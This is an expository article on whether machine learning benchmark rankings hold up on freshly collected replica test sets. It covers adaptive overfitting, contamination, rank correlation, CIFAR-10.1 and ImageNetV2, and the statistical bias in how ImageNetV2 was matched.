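# Whether model rankings survive freshly collected replicas of machine learning test sets

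## What a replica of a test set can and cannot tell

Machine learning researchers compare models by scoring them on the same test set. A test set is a fixed collection of questions, images or prompts with known right answers, which should not have appeared in the models' training data. The score is usually accuracy, the share of items a model gets right. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) divides a benchmark into four parts: a learning problem, a dataset split into training and test parts, a metric, and a public leaderboard that ranks the models by score. In its example, MNIST, the learning problem is to identify the handwritten digit in a small grey image.

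Researchers reuse popular test sets for years. CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes such as frogs and trucks, appears in more than 15,000 papers according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, not counting the many trial runs behind each paper. This reuse raises doubt about whether the scores still mean what they seem to mean. The obvious check is to build a replica, a new test set made by the same recipe as the original test set, and score the same models on both. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) compares this to repeating an experiment in medicine or psychology with new participants.

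In most replica studies, the models' absolute scores fell but their order largely held. How reassuring a stable order is depends on what the replica measures. Doubt about whether results carry over to new data also applies to safety benchmarks, the fixed sets of prompts or scenarios that developers use to score how often a model behaves harmfully or refuses to.

### Why a test score means anything

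People test a model on 10,000 images to learn how well it will do on new ones. They want to know its expected accuracy, which is its average accuracy over an endless supply of items from the same source, which statisticians call a distribution. A test score estimates that average as a poll of 10,000 voters estimates the opinion of a country.

Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify the estimate. The test items must be independent of the model, they must be independent draws from one distribution, and there must be enough of them. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) point out in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* that with 10,000 items, the 95% confidence interval around an accuracy is at most one percentage point either way. Even a 99.99% interval is at most two points either way.

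Reusing a test set weakens the independence condition. Suppose a developer tries fifty variants of a model, scores each on the test set and publishes the best. A second developer starts from the published variant and does the same. Neither developer trained on the test items, but both used scores on those items to choose a model. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) takes the strict view that a test set can never again be a true test set in the full sense once information from it has reached the person building the model.

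### Adaptive overfitting and contamination

Adaptive overfitting occurs when a test score overstates a model's performance because its developers made choices guided by earlier scores on the same items. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) describes a procedure that produces it from random guesses alone. The procedure scores 1,000 "models" that answer 1,000 yes/no items by coin flip, discards every model that did no better than chance, and has the rest vote on each item. About half the models remain, each slightly better than chance on these items by luck, and the vote combines their small advantages. It scores about 71% on the test set but 50% on new items.

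In general, if someone picks $k$ models one after another, using earlier scores on $n$ items to choose each one, a score can differ from its true value by an amount of order $\sqrt{k/n}$. For $k$ models fixed in advance, the worst error is only of order $\sqrt{\log k / n}$. With 10,000 items and 1,000 models, and ignoring constants, these errors are 0.32 and 0.03. The larger figure is a worst case, and the error in practice could be much smaller because people don't develop models by combining random predictions.

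*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes a more ordinary way for the same problem to arise. An analyst uses a set-aside sample to see which variables correlate with the answer, builds a classifier, and then scores it on that same sample, so the score is too high. Cross-validation, which rotates the part of the data used for testing, does not fix this. Before the paper introduced its method, the only known safe approach was to collect a fresh sample every time a choice depended on an earlier result. A replica provides a fresh sample, but only years after those choices were made.

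Contamination is a different fault, in which test items or close copies of them appear in the model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) counts paraphrases, translations and online discussions of the items as well as exact copies, since any of these can preserve the structure of a problem. Deliberate contamination easily raised scores in an experiment reported in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025). One copy of a small language model was trained further on 15,000 clean examples, and another on 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of six whole benchmarks. Average accuracy on those benchmarks was 42.5% for the clean copy and 53.3% for the contaminated one.

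Contamination also happens unintentionally. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) classed 27.7% of the entries in MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions, as contaminated by a single public training corpus.

The literature often conflates contamination with adaptive overfitting. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), for instance, describes how a field gradually selects methods that suit a popular benchmark, compares this to overusing a validation set, and then says the process effectively contaminates the benchmark. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Perfectly filtering the training data would end contamination but do nothing about adaptive overfitting. The two may also affect models differently. Contamination depends on what each developer happened to scrape, so a weaker model that has seen more of the test set can outrank a better one that has seen less.

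### Splitting a drop into its parts

Suppose a model scores lower on the replica than on the original test set. Recht and colleagues split the change into three parts. Write $A_S$ for accuracy on the original items and $A_{S'}$ for accuracy on the replica. Write $A_D$ and $A_{D'}$ for the expected accuracies on the two distributions behind them. Then

$$A_S - A_{S'} = (A_S - A_D) + (A_D - A_{D'}) + (A_{D'} - A_{S'}).$$

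The term $A_S - A_D$ is the adaptivity gap, the amount by which the model's score on the original items exceeds what it would get on unseen items from the same distribution. The name is a little narrow, because contamination also inflates this term. So does luck in the draw of the original items, though with 10,000 of them it adds about a point at most. The distribution gap, $A_D - A_{D'}$, arises because nobody can repeat the original collection procedure exactly. If the new annotators are slightly more willing to accept an odd photograph of a teapot, the replica contains more such photographs and every model may score lower on it. The last term, $A_{D'} - A_{S'}$, is sampling error in the replica. The paper calls it the generalization gap and works with error rates instead of accuracies, which flips the signs of all three terms.

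The split is an identity, so it always holds. The trouble is that two of the four quantities in it are invisible. Here are two invented histories of the same model, in percentage points:

| | History 1 | History 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the original test set | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Expected score, original distribution | 88.0 | 84.0 |
| Expected score, replica's distribution | 83.0 | 83.0 |
| Score on the replica | 82.5 | 82.5 |
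| Adaptivity gap | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Distribution gap | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Sampling error | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose a model scores 90% on the original test set and 82.5% on a replica of 10,000 items. Sampling error on a replica that size is likely to be much smaller than 7.5 points, so chance does not explain the drop. But the two scores alone don't show whether the model badly overfitted the original test set or the replica is harder.

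Comparing several models can help distinguish adaptive overfitting from a distribution gap. Later models follow more rounds of tuning on the same items, so they should show more adaptive overfitting if there is any. If three models, from oldest to newest, scored 80, 85 and 90 on the original test set, replica scores of 76, 78 and 79 would look like adaptive overfitting, because the five-point gains on the original shrink to two points and then one on the replica. Replica scores of 68, 76 and 84 would look like a harder test that better models handle better. Recht and colleagues found the second pattern on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much larger benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, and concluded that the drops came mainly from the distribution gap.

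This is good evidence against overfitting from test set reuse, but it isn't proof. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that if reuse had inflated every model's score by the same five points, the pattern across models would look the same as with no overfitting. An adaptivity gap that grew over time could also go unnoticed if the distribution gap shrank faster. Ruling out both possibilities takes a replica with no distribution gap, such as a random half of the original collection kept unused for years. They knew of no such set for either benchmark.

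### Score, order and size of difference

"The benchmark held up" can mean at least three things: models keep their absolute scores, so that one with 90% on the original items gets about 90% on new ones; models keep their order; or the differences between models stay the same size, so that a two-point lead remains two points.

Two models can keep their order on a replica even if their scores and the gap between them change. If they score 90 and 88 on the original items and 80 and 78 on the replica, the scores have changed but the order and the two-point lead have not. If the replica scores are 80 and 72, only the order is the same. On CIFAR-10, a one-point lead on the original items corresponded to a lead of about 1.7 points on the replica. Leads can also shrink, as in a relabelling of ImageNet cited by Freiesleben and Zezulka, where experts allowed several correct labels per image and the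 gains from one model to the next became smaller.

Which claim matters depends on the decision. Choosing between two models requires only that their order is right, even if the absolute scores are wrong. Deciding whether a model is accurate enough to use at all requires correct absolute scores, and deciding whether the better model is worth ten times the price requires knowing the size of its lead.

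Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, are careful on this point. They built a dataset that matches ImageNet in scale and otherwise differs from it drastically, trained well-known model designs on it, and reported two separate results: the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, and the relative improvement of each design over earlier ones correlated strongly between the two datasets. (Because they trained the models anew, this is a test of designs. A replica tests finished models.)

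### Measuring agreement between two orders

Studies usually sum up the agreement between two rankings in one number, a rank correlation, which runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for exactly reversed ones. Two versions are common. Take five invented models:

| Model | Original score | Replica score | Original rank | Replica rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92.0 | 85.0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 88.0 | 80.0 | 2 | 2 |
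| C | 85.2 | 76.9 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 85.0 | 77.1 | 4 | 3 |
| E | 78.0 | 68.0 | 5 | 5 |

Spearman's rho works from the change in each model's rank, $d$. With $n$ models and no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

C and D each moved one place, so the squared changes add up to 2 and rho is $1 - 12/120 = 0.9$. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of models that keep their order minus the number that reverse, divided by the total number of pairs. Five models make ten pairs, and only the pair C and D reverses, so tau is $(9-1)/10 = 0.8$.

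Rho and tau depend only on the models' ranks, so the size of the gaps between scores doesn't affect them. C led D by a fifth of a point, a gap small enough for sampling error to reverse. A led B by four points, so a swap between them would be surprising. Yet if A and B had swapped instead of C and D, rho and tau would still have been 0.9 and 0.8.

The coefficients also depend heavily on which other models are in the list. Suppose three near-tied models come out in exactly reversed order and every other model keeps its rank. In a list of five models, rho is then 0.6 and tau is 0.4, but in a list of twenty they are 0.99 and 0.97, because the longer list has many more pairs that are easy to rank. A study that includes a few very weak old models can therefore report a high correlation that provides little evidence about the order of the top few, which are usually the models people are choosing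 between.

In real rankings, too, a model can move several places while rho for the whole list stays high. On CIFAR-10, one of the 34 models that Recht and colleagues tested fell from 12th to 16th, yet rho is still about 0.98. *RehearsalBench* (2026), a test of whether language models can forecast the effects of changes in a company, compared its ranking of 12 models with their ranking on real changes and found a rho of 0.92. The model in second place on the benchmark came fifth on the real changes, where the models ranked fourth to eighth had nearly level scores. With so few models, rho is uncertain. When the researchers resampled the real changes, its 95% interval ran from 0.50 to 0.92.

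Some reshuffling is therefore no evidence against the original test set. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026), a test of 899 items, shows how much to expect from chance. When the top ten models were repeatedly re-ranked on random halves of the items, the average tau with the full ranking was 0.89, and the leader kept first place 94% of the time. The paper warns, however, that the full test cannot reliably separate models less than about two points apart. If a replica reorders models that close, it doesn't indicate a problem with the original test set, but reordering models ten points apart does.

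Researchers have made the comparison in several ways. Some collected new items by the original procedure, while others used items held back from the original collection. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) used held-back items from over a hundred Kaggle competitions, in which a separate test set, used only once, decided the final ranking. For language models, researchers have also written new questions in the style of the old ones and compared results on old public benchmarks with results on later tests.

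## Newly collected images: CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2

In 2019 Recht and colleagues published CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, replicas of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets built by following the original procedures. Researchers had competed on both originals for almost ten years, and the creators of both had documented how they chose their images. Recht and colleagues scored 34 models on CIFAR-10.1 and 67 on ImageNetV2. Newer models have long since overtaken all of them, but the pattern across the models still matters.

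### Collecting the images

The creators of CIFAR-10 took their pictures from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million 32-by-32-pixel colour images that other researchers had gathered by typing about 75,000 nouns into search engines. Paid students picked out good examples of ten classes, and the CIFAR-10 creators checked their choices. Plenty of suitable pictures remained, so Recht and colleagues could collect new images from the same source.

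The CIFAR-10.1 team first matched every CIFAR-10 image to its exact copy in Tiny Images, which told them the search word used to find it. The search words matter because the classes contain images that their names might not suggest. In the airplane class, for example, the most common search word is "stealth bomber". For each class, the team kept the 25 most common words, which together cover more than 95% of CIFAR-10, and aimed for the same mix in the replica. One graduate student took the role of the original student labellers and selected about 9,000 candidates, looking at the existing CIFAR-10 images for each word before choosing new ones. Another took the role of the original researchers and removed unclear images. The final set has about 2,000 images, with no near-copies of anything in CIFAR-10.

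Replicating ImageNet took more work. The dataset has 1.2 million training images, 50,000 validation images, and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers never released. Most papers report scores on the validation images, which developers can use as often as they like, so Recht and colleagues treated those as the original test set. Nearly all the validation images came from Flickr, a photo-sharing site. The team searched Flickr for the names and synonyms of all 1,000 classes, starting with photographs from the year after ImageNet's 2012 release, and collected 208,145 candidates. They sorted the results by upload date because Flickr's "relevance" ordering might rely on a model trained on ImageNet, which would rank pictures that such models already recognise higher.

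Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, then looked at grids of 48 images and ticked the ones that showed a given class. At least ten workers saw each grid. The share of workers who ticked an image is its selection frequency, a rough measure of how easy the image is. Every grid included a few original ImageNet images, so the same workers rated old and new images. For the main version of ImageNetV2, the team sorted each class's original images into five bands of selection frequency and drew ten new images per class in the same proportions, for a total of 10,000.

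Finally, the authors reviewed every image and replaced bad ones until the set stopped changing, which took 33 rounds. In one round, about half the "great white shark" pictures showed museum models or statues, far more than in ImageNet, so the authors replaced some with pictures of live sharks. Such choices are subjective, but they don't explain the models' low scores, because the review raised the accuracy of a ResNet, a widely used type of neural network, by about four points. The authors didn't score any models on either replica until its images were final.

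### Lower scores in nearly the same order

Every model scored lower on the replica. The drops ranged from 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and from about 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. (The ImageNet range leaves out three versions of an older, non-neural method, which started from much lower scores and lost 6 to 11 points.) These are some of the models, with their ranks among all 34 or 67:

| Test set | Model | Original score | Replica score | Drop | Original rank | Replica rank |
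|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 95.9 | 89.7 | 6.2 | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 8.3 | 23 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-15 | 93.0 | 84.9 | 8.1 | 27 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (non-neural) | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet | 82.5 | 72.2 | 10.3 | 4 | 1 |
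| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 12.3 | 43 | 44 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 64 | 64 |

These drops are large by the field's standards. ImageNet researchers also report top-5 accuracy, which counts a model as right if the correct label is among its five best guesses. On that measure, the best model fell from 96% to 90%. The best entry in ImageNet's annual competition scored 89% in 2013 and 93% in 2014, so the drop amounted to about five years of progress.

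A straight line predicts the replica scores well. In percentage points, the fitted lines are

$$\text{CIFAR-10:}\quad \text{new} = 1.69 \times \text{old} - 72.7$$

$$\text{ImageNet:}\quad \text{new} = 1.11 \times \text{old} - 20.2$$

For a model that scores 93% on CIFAR-10, the fitted line predicts 84.5% on CIFAR-10.1, close to VGG-15's actual 84.9%. Both slopes are above 1 (95% intervals of 1.63 to 1.76 for CIFAR-10 and 1.07 to 1.19 for ImageNet), so leads grew on the replicas. The lines only make sense near the scores they were fitted to, since a model with 40% on CIFAR-10 would get a negative predicted score on CIFAR-10.1.

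Across the 67 ImageNet models, Spearman's rho between the two rankings is 0.997, higher than for CIFAR-10. Much of the agreement on both benchmarks comes from models that are far apart in accuracy. Among the ten best CIFAR-10 models alone, rho is 0.88. Among the next ten, whose original scores all lie between 95.0% and 96.6%, rho is 0.68. These lower values are weak evidence against the CIFAR-10 ranking, because a score near 90% on the 2,000 images of CIFAR-10.1 is uncertain by more than a point in either direction.

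Among the top five models on ImageNet, only those with nearly equal accuracy changed places on ImageNetV2. Two versions of PNASNet ranked first and second on the original test, followed by two versions of NASNet, both designs found by automated search. On ImageNetV2 both NASNets moved ahead of both PNASNets. But the four models were within 0.4 points of each other on the original and within about 0.1 on the replica, so neither test gave much reason to prefer one design. The fifth model was more than a point behind on both tests and stayed fifth.

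### A 14-point spread from one cleaning choice

Recht and colleagues built two other versions of ImageNetV2 from the same pool of Flickr photographs, changing only how they used selection frequency to choose the images. The version described above, which gave the 11-to-14-point drops, is called MatchedFrequency.

| Version | Rule for choosing ten images per class | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy | ResNet-152 score | ResNet-152 rank |
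|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ImageNet | | 0.71 | | 78.3 | 21 |
| MatchedFrequency | Same mix of frequencies as the original | 0.73 | −11.8 | 67.0 | 21 |
| Threshold0.7 | Any images with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 | 75.3 | 22 |
| TopImages | The images with the highest frequencies | 0.93 | +2.1 | 80.3 | 21 |

The average score changes by about 14 points from MatchedFrequency to TopImages. That is roughly the gap between the best and worst neural networks tested, excluding AlexNet and a couple of small networks designed to match it. Yet each version contains correctly labelled photographs from the same website, and workers on average selected more than 70% of them. Someone building an image test from scratch could reasonably have chosen any of the three rules.

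An absolute score such as ResNet-152's 78.3% depends heavily on how strictly somebody filtered the photographs, so it is not a general measure of how well the model recognises objects in photographs. If a buyer had required 75% accuracy, ResNet-152 would have passed on the original test set and two of the new versions but failed on the third. On the MatchedFrequency images that only 40% to 60% of workers had selected, average accuracy was about 20 points lower than on the whole set.

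ResNet-152's rank barely changed. The filtering rule did change the order of nearly tied models. A PNASNet came first on the original test set and on Threshold0.7, and a NASNet came first on the other two, but the lead was never more than about 0.3 points.

One result in the table is puzzling. Workers selected the MatchedFrequency images slightly more often than the originals, so by that measure they should have been no harder, but models did far worse on them. (*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) traces a large part of the drop to a statistical bias in the matching.)

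### Did reuse of the test sets cause the drops?

Recht and colleagues did not think that tuning on the original test sets explained the drops in accuracy, because they found no diminishing returns. Later models had been tuned more on the same images but lost fewer points than earlier ones. The best CIFAR-10 model lost 2.9 points, while the weakest, a version of the older random-features method, lost 15.4. In the earlier CIFAR-only report, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, the top model's lead over a standard ResNet grew from 4 points to 8. On ImageNet, PNASNet's lead over ResNet-152 grew from 4.6 points to 5.2.

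The comparison between the two benchmarks supports the same conclusion. CIFAR-10 is small and experiments on it take little compute, so developers have probably tuned to it more than to ImageNet, but its best model lost far less accuracy than ImageNet's best.

This is strong evidence that the progress was real, but weaker evidence for the paper's further claim that better models were also more robust to the change of images. Scores near 100% have little room to differ, which complicates comparisons in percentage points. If a replica doubled every model's errors, a model at 98% would lose 2 points and a model at 84% would lose 16, despite the same proportional increase in errors, and the slope of the line would be exactly 2.

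Here are three measures of the loss, calculated from the published scores. The last uses the probit scale, which replaces an accuracy with the matching point on a standard normal curve and so stretches differences near 100%. Recht and colleagues found that a straight line fits their ImageNet results better on this scale than in plain percentages.

| Test set | Model | Points lost | Errors multiplied by | Loss on the probit scale |
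|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment (best) | 2.9 | 2.8 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-15 | 8.1 | 2.2 | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (weakest version) | 15.4 | 1.9 | 0.50 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet (best) | 10.7 | 1.6 | 0.36 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 12.5 | 1.3 | 0.31 |

The best models lost the fewest percentage points of accuracy, but their error rates grew by the largest factor. The best CIFAR-10 model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 4.5%. On the probit scale, the CIFAR-10 models lost about the same amount as each other, and among the ImageNet models, PNASNet lost slightly more than AlexNet. So whether the better models' leads grew depends a lot on the choice of scale, especially on CIFAR-10. On all of these scales, models that did better on the original test set also did better on the replica, by margins too large to be luck.

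The ceiling probably also explains the one result that looked like diminishing returns, a slope of only 0.88 for top-5 accuracy on TopImages, where the best models reach 97%. Recht and colleagues left open whether overfitting or the ceiling caused it. Overfitting seems less likely because it inflates the original scores, which should flatten the line for every replica, but the line for top-5 accuracy on MatchedFrequency is not flattened.

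There could still be a penalty of the same size for every model, which the slope of the line can't reveal. Some of their other experiments are relevant to this possibility, though.

In one experiment, they searched a grid of 175 combinations of training settings for a VGG network to find the best score on the new CIFAR-10 images. If the standard settings had gained several points from a lucky fit with the old test images, settings chosen for the new images should have raised the new score by a similar amount. The best combination raised it only from 85.3% to 85.8%.

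In another check, Recht and colleagues moved the original CIFAR-10 test images into the training data, held out a fifth of the old training images as a test set, and retrained three models. They repeated this for each fifth. A VGG network that scored 93.6% on the original test images scored between 93.5% and 94.0% on the held-out ones. A similar experiment with a ResNet on ImageNet also found almost no change. If tuning to the original test images had made scores on them much higher, scores on the held-out images should have been clearly lower. The check isn't conclusive, because developers may also have tuned their designs to the training images, as Recht and colleagues point out for ImageNet.

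Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison with far more models in *Accuracy on the Line*. On the probit scale, a straight line accounted for 99.5% of the variation in CIFAR-10.1 scores across 1,060 models and 99.6% of the variation in ImageNetV2 scores across 219. The CIFAR-10 models included old methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels an image by finding the most similar training images. Using another CIFAR-10 replica, they also found that varying the models' settings, the number of passes networks made through the training data, or the share of that data used (down to 1%) moved models along the line and not off it.

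The result makes a constant penalty harder to believe, although Miller and colleagues weren't testing for overfitting. A half-trained network has gained little from years of tuning by other researchers. If that tuning had added five points to the famous designs' original scores, those designs should do visibly worse on the replica than the line through untuned models predicts. A small penalty could still go unnoticed, as could one built into the designs themselves, because the half-trained networks share those designs.

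### Harder images or just different ones

If overfitting didn't cause the drops, something about the images did. Recht and colleagues described the new images as slightly harder, but the images seem to be harder only for models. Nine graduate students labelled the images that were hardest for models in CIFAR-10 and in the replica, without knowing which set each came from. On average, the students did 0.8 points better on the new images. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) reports a more thorough test, with five people who trained for the task during a year-long experiment. These people were equally accurate on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, while every model was less accurate on ImageNetV2.

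One explanation for the drop in accuracy is that training on CIFAR-10 makes a model depend on peculiarities of CIFAR-10 images. Miller and colleagues tested this with ImageNet networks that had never trained on CIFAR-10. They showed the networks enlarged CIFAR-10 images and allowed only answers that matched a CIFAR-10 class. For these comparisons they mainly used CIFAR-10.2, a second replica, which Lu, Nott and colleagues describe in *CIFAR 10.2*. The ImageNet networks lost some accuracy on the replica, but less than CIFAR-10 models with similar original scores. So the drop seems to come partly from what models learn in training and partly from images that are harder for current networks in general.

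The ranking can therefore change too, because a network trained on ImageNet and one trained on CIFAR-10 with equal scores on the original test set would score differently on the replica. The order held so well in 2019 partly because nearly all the models on each benchmark had learned from the same training set. When Miller and colleagues further trained ImageNet networks on CIFAR-10, the networks returned to the common line relating original and replica accuracy.

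The difference between the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1 images is subtle. Recht and colleagues trained networks to tell the two test sets apart, and the best network classified 53.1% of images correctly, which is not clearly better than guessing. *AutoSciDACT* (2025) instead compares groups of images, 8,500 from the old test set and 1,500 from the new one, and reports a clear shift. The two results are compatible because a difference too small to show which set a single image came from can still be detected across 1,500 images.

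### Later uses and disputes

Some researchers used the replicas for their original purpose, to guard against adaptive overfitting. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) includes results on CIFAR-10.1 for this reason. Its classifiers, trained on deliberately altered images, scored 44% and 55%, better than the 2019 line predicted. Others became more interested in the drop in accuracy itself, as an example of how models perform when the data change. Taori, Dave and colleagues compared 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020). They found that models that were robust to artificial changes, such as added noise, were often little or no more robust to natural changes than other models.

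Apart from statistical bias, the main dispute concerns labels. ImageNet gives each image one correct label, but a photograph of a desk might show a monitor, a keyboard and a mouse. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, argue that ImageNetV2 has many more such images, so models lose points there for giving valid answers. By their count, about 48% of ImageNetV2 images have several valid labels, against about 16% in ImageNet. Across the 315 models they scored, accuracy fell by 6 to 14 points from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 when only one label per image counted as correct. When any valid label counted, accuracy fell by 0 to 11 points, and 78 models lost less than one point. On a stricter measure of whether a model finds all the valid labels, scores fell by 0 to 6 points.

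The 48% and 16% are hard to compare because the two sets of labels came from different projects. The ImageNet labels came from *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer and colleagues, 2020), in which people reviewed an image only if at least one model disagreed with its original label. About half of the 50,000 images therefore kept their single label without review. When Shankar and colleagues had the same people examine 1,000 images from each set, the shares with multiple labels were much closer, at 34.4% for ImageNetV2 and 30.0% for ImageNet. The models they tested were still less accurate on ImageNetV2 after they allowed for multiple labels. Multiple labels probably explain some of the drop, but less than Anzaku and colleagues suggest.

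Their study also scored models on finding every object in artificial images made from cut-out objects on a black background. A version of VOLO, an image network, came third on this test, though it ranked 56th of the 315 on ordinary ImageNet accuracy. No model in the 2019 study moved nearly that far on a replica, so changing what counts as a good answer changed the rankings much more than changing the pictures did.

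Beyer and colleagues raised a different objection, which applies directly to the claim of no diminishing returns. They collected better labels for the old ImageNet images and found that recent models' gains were substantially smaller than on the original labels. They asked whether the field had begun to overfit to the quirks of ImageNet's labelling procedure. ImageNetV2 is poorly suited to answering that question because Recht and colleagues copied the procedure as faithfully as they could. A model that has learned which of two objects in a photograph ImageNet's labellers would tend to name will score higher on both the original and the replica.

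## How much of the ImageNetV2 drop came from the way it was built

Recht and colleagues wanted the ImageNetV2 images to be as hard as ImageNet's, so they matched the two sets on selection frequency. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues argue that this matching made the replica harder. They estimate that it caused 8.1 of the 11.7 points that models lost on average.

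### Matching on a noisy measurement

Engstrom and colleagues explain the problem with two piles of coins. Pile A holds rigged coins that always land heads, and pile B holds fair coins. To find coins in pile B that behave like those in pile A, a collector flips each one ten times and keeps those that land heads every time. A fair coin does that about once in 1,024 attempts, so a pile of 100,000 would supply about 98 matches. Their recorded flips are identical to those of the rigged coins, but about half of any new flips will be tails. The first ten flips can't reveal the mistake because the collector used them to choose the coins.

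The candidate photographs for ImageNetV2 were like pile B. Each had a true selection frequency, the share of all possible workers who would tick it, but Recht and colleagues had to estimate it from about ten workers. Some estimates were too high and others too low. These errors cancel out across the whole pool, but not among the photographs with high scores. The pool came straight from Flickr searches and contained many poor examples, so a high score often belonged to a mediocre photograph whose estimate was too high. ImageNet's images had already passed a quality filter years earlier, so the same score was more likely to reflect a high true frequency. Matching on the measured score therefore tended to pair a new image with an old one that had a higher true frequency.

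A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the true selection frequencies in the pool follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, $a$ and $b$. ImageNet's frequencies follow a beta distribution with $a+1$ and $b$, which leans a little higher. If $n$ workers rate each image and the builder picks candidates so that the measured scores match ImageNet's, the replica is a mixture:

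$$\text{replica} = \frac{n}{n+a+b}\times\text{intended distribution} \;+\; \frac{a+b}{n+a+b}\times\text{raw pool}.$$

With $a = b = 2$, a replica built with ten workers per image is 71% the intended distribution and 29% raw pool. With forty workers, the split is 91% and 9%. Adding workers shrinks the raw pool's share but never brings it to zero.

The mixture arises because some images with low true frequencies get high scores by chance and are accepted. To reproduce ImageNet's distribution exactly, the builder would have to accept each candidate with a probability proportional to its true frequency $s$, so an image at 90% would be nine times as likely to be accepted as one at 10%. With noisy scores, the probability is proportional to $ns + a$. For ten workers and $a = 2$, the image at 90% is less than four times as likely to be accepted (11 to 3).

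In this example, the average true frequency is 50% in the pool and 60% in ImageNet. A replica built with ten workers per image would have an average true frequency of 57%, but the ratings used to build it would average 60%.

### Measuring again with forty workers

To find out whether this had happened to ImageNetV2, Engstrom and colleagues collected new ratings for all its images and for a sample of ImageNet images. Forty workers saw each image, in grids that mixed images from both datasets with other photographs.

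| | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average selection frequency, first study | 71% | 73% |
| Average selection frequency, new ratings | 85.2% | 80.7% |

The replica's two-point advantage became a deficit of 4.5 points, as the coin analogy would predict.

Both averages also rose a lot, which needs a separate explanation. Workers in the new study earned about twice as much per grid and needed a good record on earlier tasks. Their grids also contained more ImageNet images. Workers didn't know which set an image came from, so these changes probably had little effect on the difference between the sets. Still, a sceptic could blame the new set-up for the reversal.

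Engstrom and colleagues therefore ran three checks on the first study's raw ratings. First, they repeated the matching with fewer workers per image. The accuracy drop grew from about 12 points with ten workers to 14 with five, as it should if noise is the cause. Second, they matched with five workers' ratings and checked the result with the rest. The replica's average selection frequency was 71% on the ratings used for matching but 69% on the others. Third, they used separate ratings to remove the worst candidates before matching. The new replica had almost the same measured selection frequency as one built from the full pool, but a model scored about 3 points higher on it.

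These checks are strong evidence that the bias exists in the original data, but weaker evidence of its size. The gap on the held-back ratings was only about 2 points, smaller than the 4.5 in the new study, even though matching with five workers should make the bias worse. Engstrom and colleagues point out that careless workers can shrink the average gap without changing how much accuracy needs correcting. If half the workers ticked nothing, the gap would halve. The first study had too few ratings per image for a reliable correction, so the estimates below depend on the new study's ratings.

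### From 11.7 points to 3.6

The correction aims to estimate how models would have scored on ImageNetV2 if its true selection frequencies had matched ImageNet's. The basic method is reweighting, which changes how much each image counts toward a model's score but leaves the model's answers the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the replica's images are hard and half are easy, and a model gets 60% of the hard ones and 84% of the easy ones right, or 72% overall. If only a quarter of the original images are hard, the model's reweighted score is 0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 84 = 78%.

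Engstrom and colleagues made three estimates:

| Method | Average drop that remains (points) |
|---|---|
| No correction | 11.7 ± 1.0 |
| Reweighting by the 40-worker ratings | 5.7 |
| The same, with a jackknife correction | 4.6 |
| Parametric model of the true frequencies | 3.6 ± 1.5 |

The first estimate treats the share of the forty workers who ticked an image as its true selection frequency. This estimate removes about half the drop, but forty ratings are still noisy, so some of the original bias remains.

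The jackknife is a standard way to estimate such a bias. It leaves out one worker's rating at a time, measures how much the estimate changes on average, and extrapolates to an unlimited number of workers. If the bias shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of workers, the extrapolation removes it completely. Here the estimated accuracy rose slightly faster than a $1/n$ bias would predict as workers were added, so 4.6 points is probably still too high.

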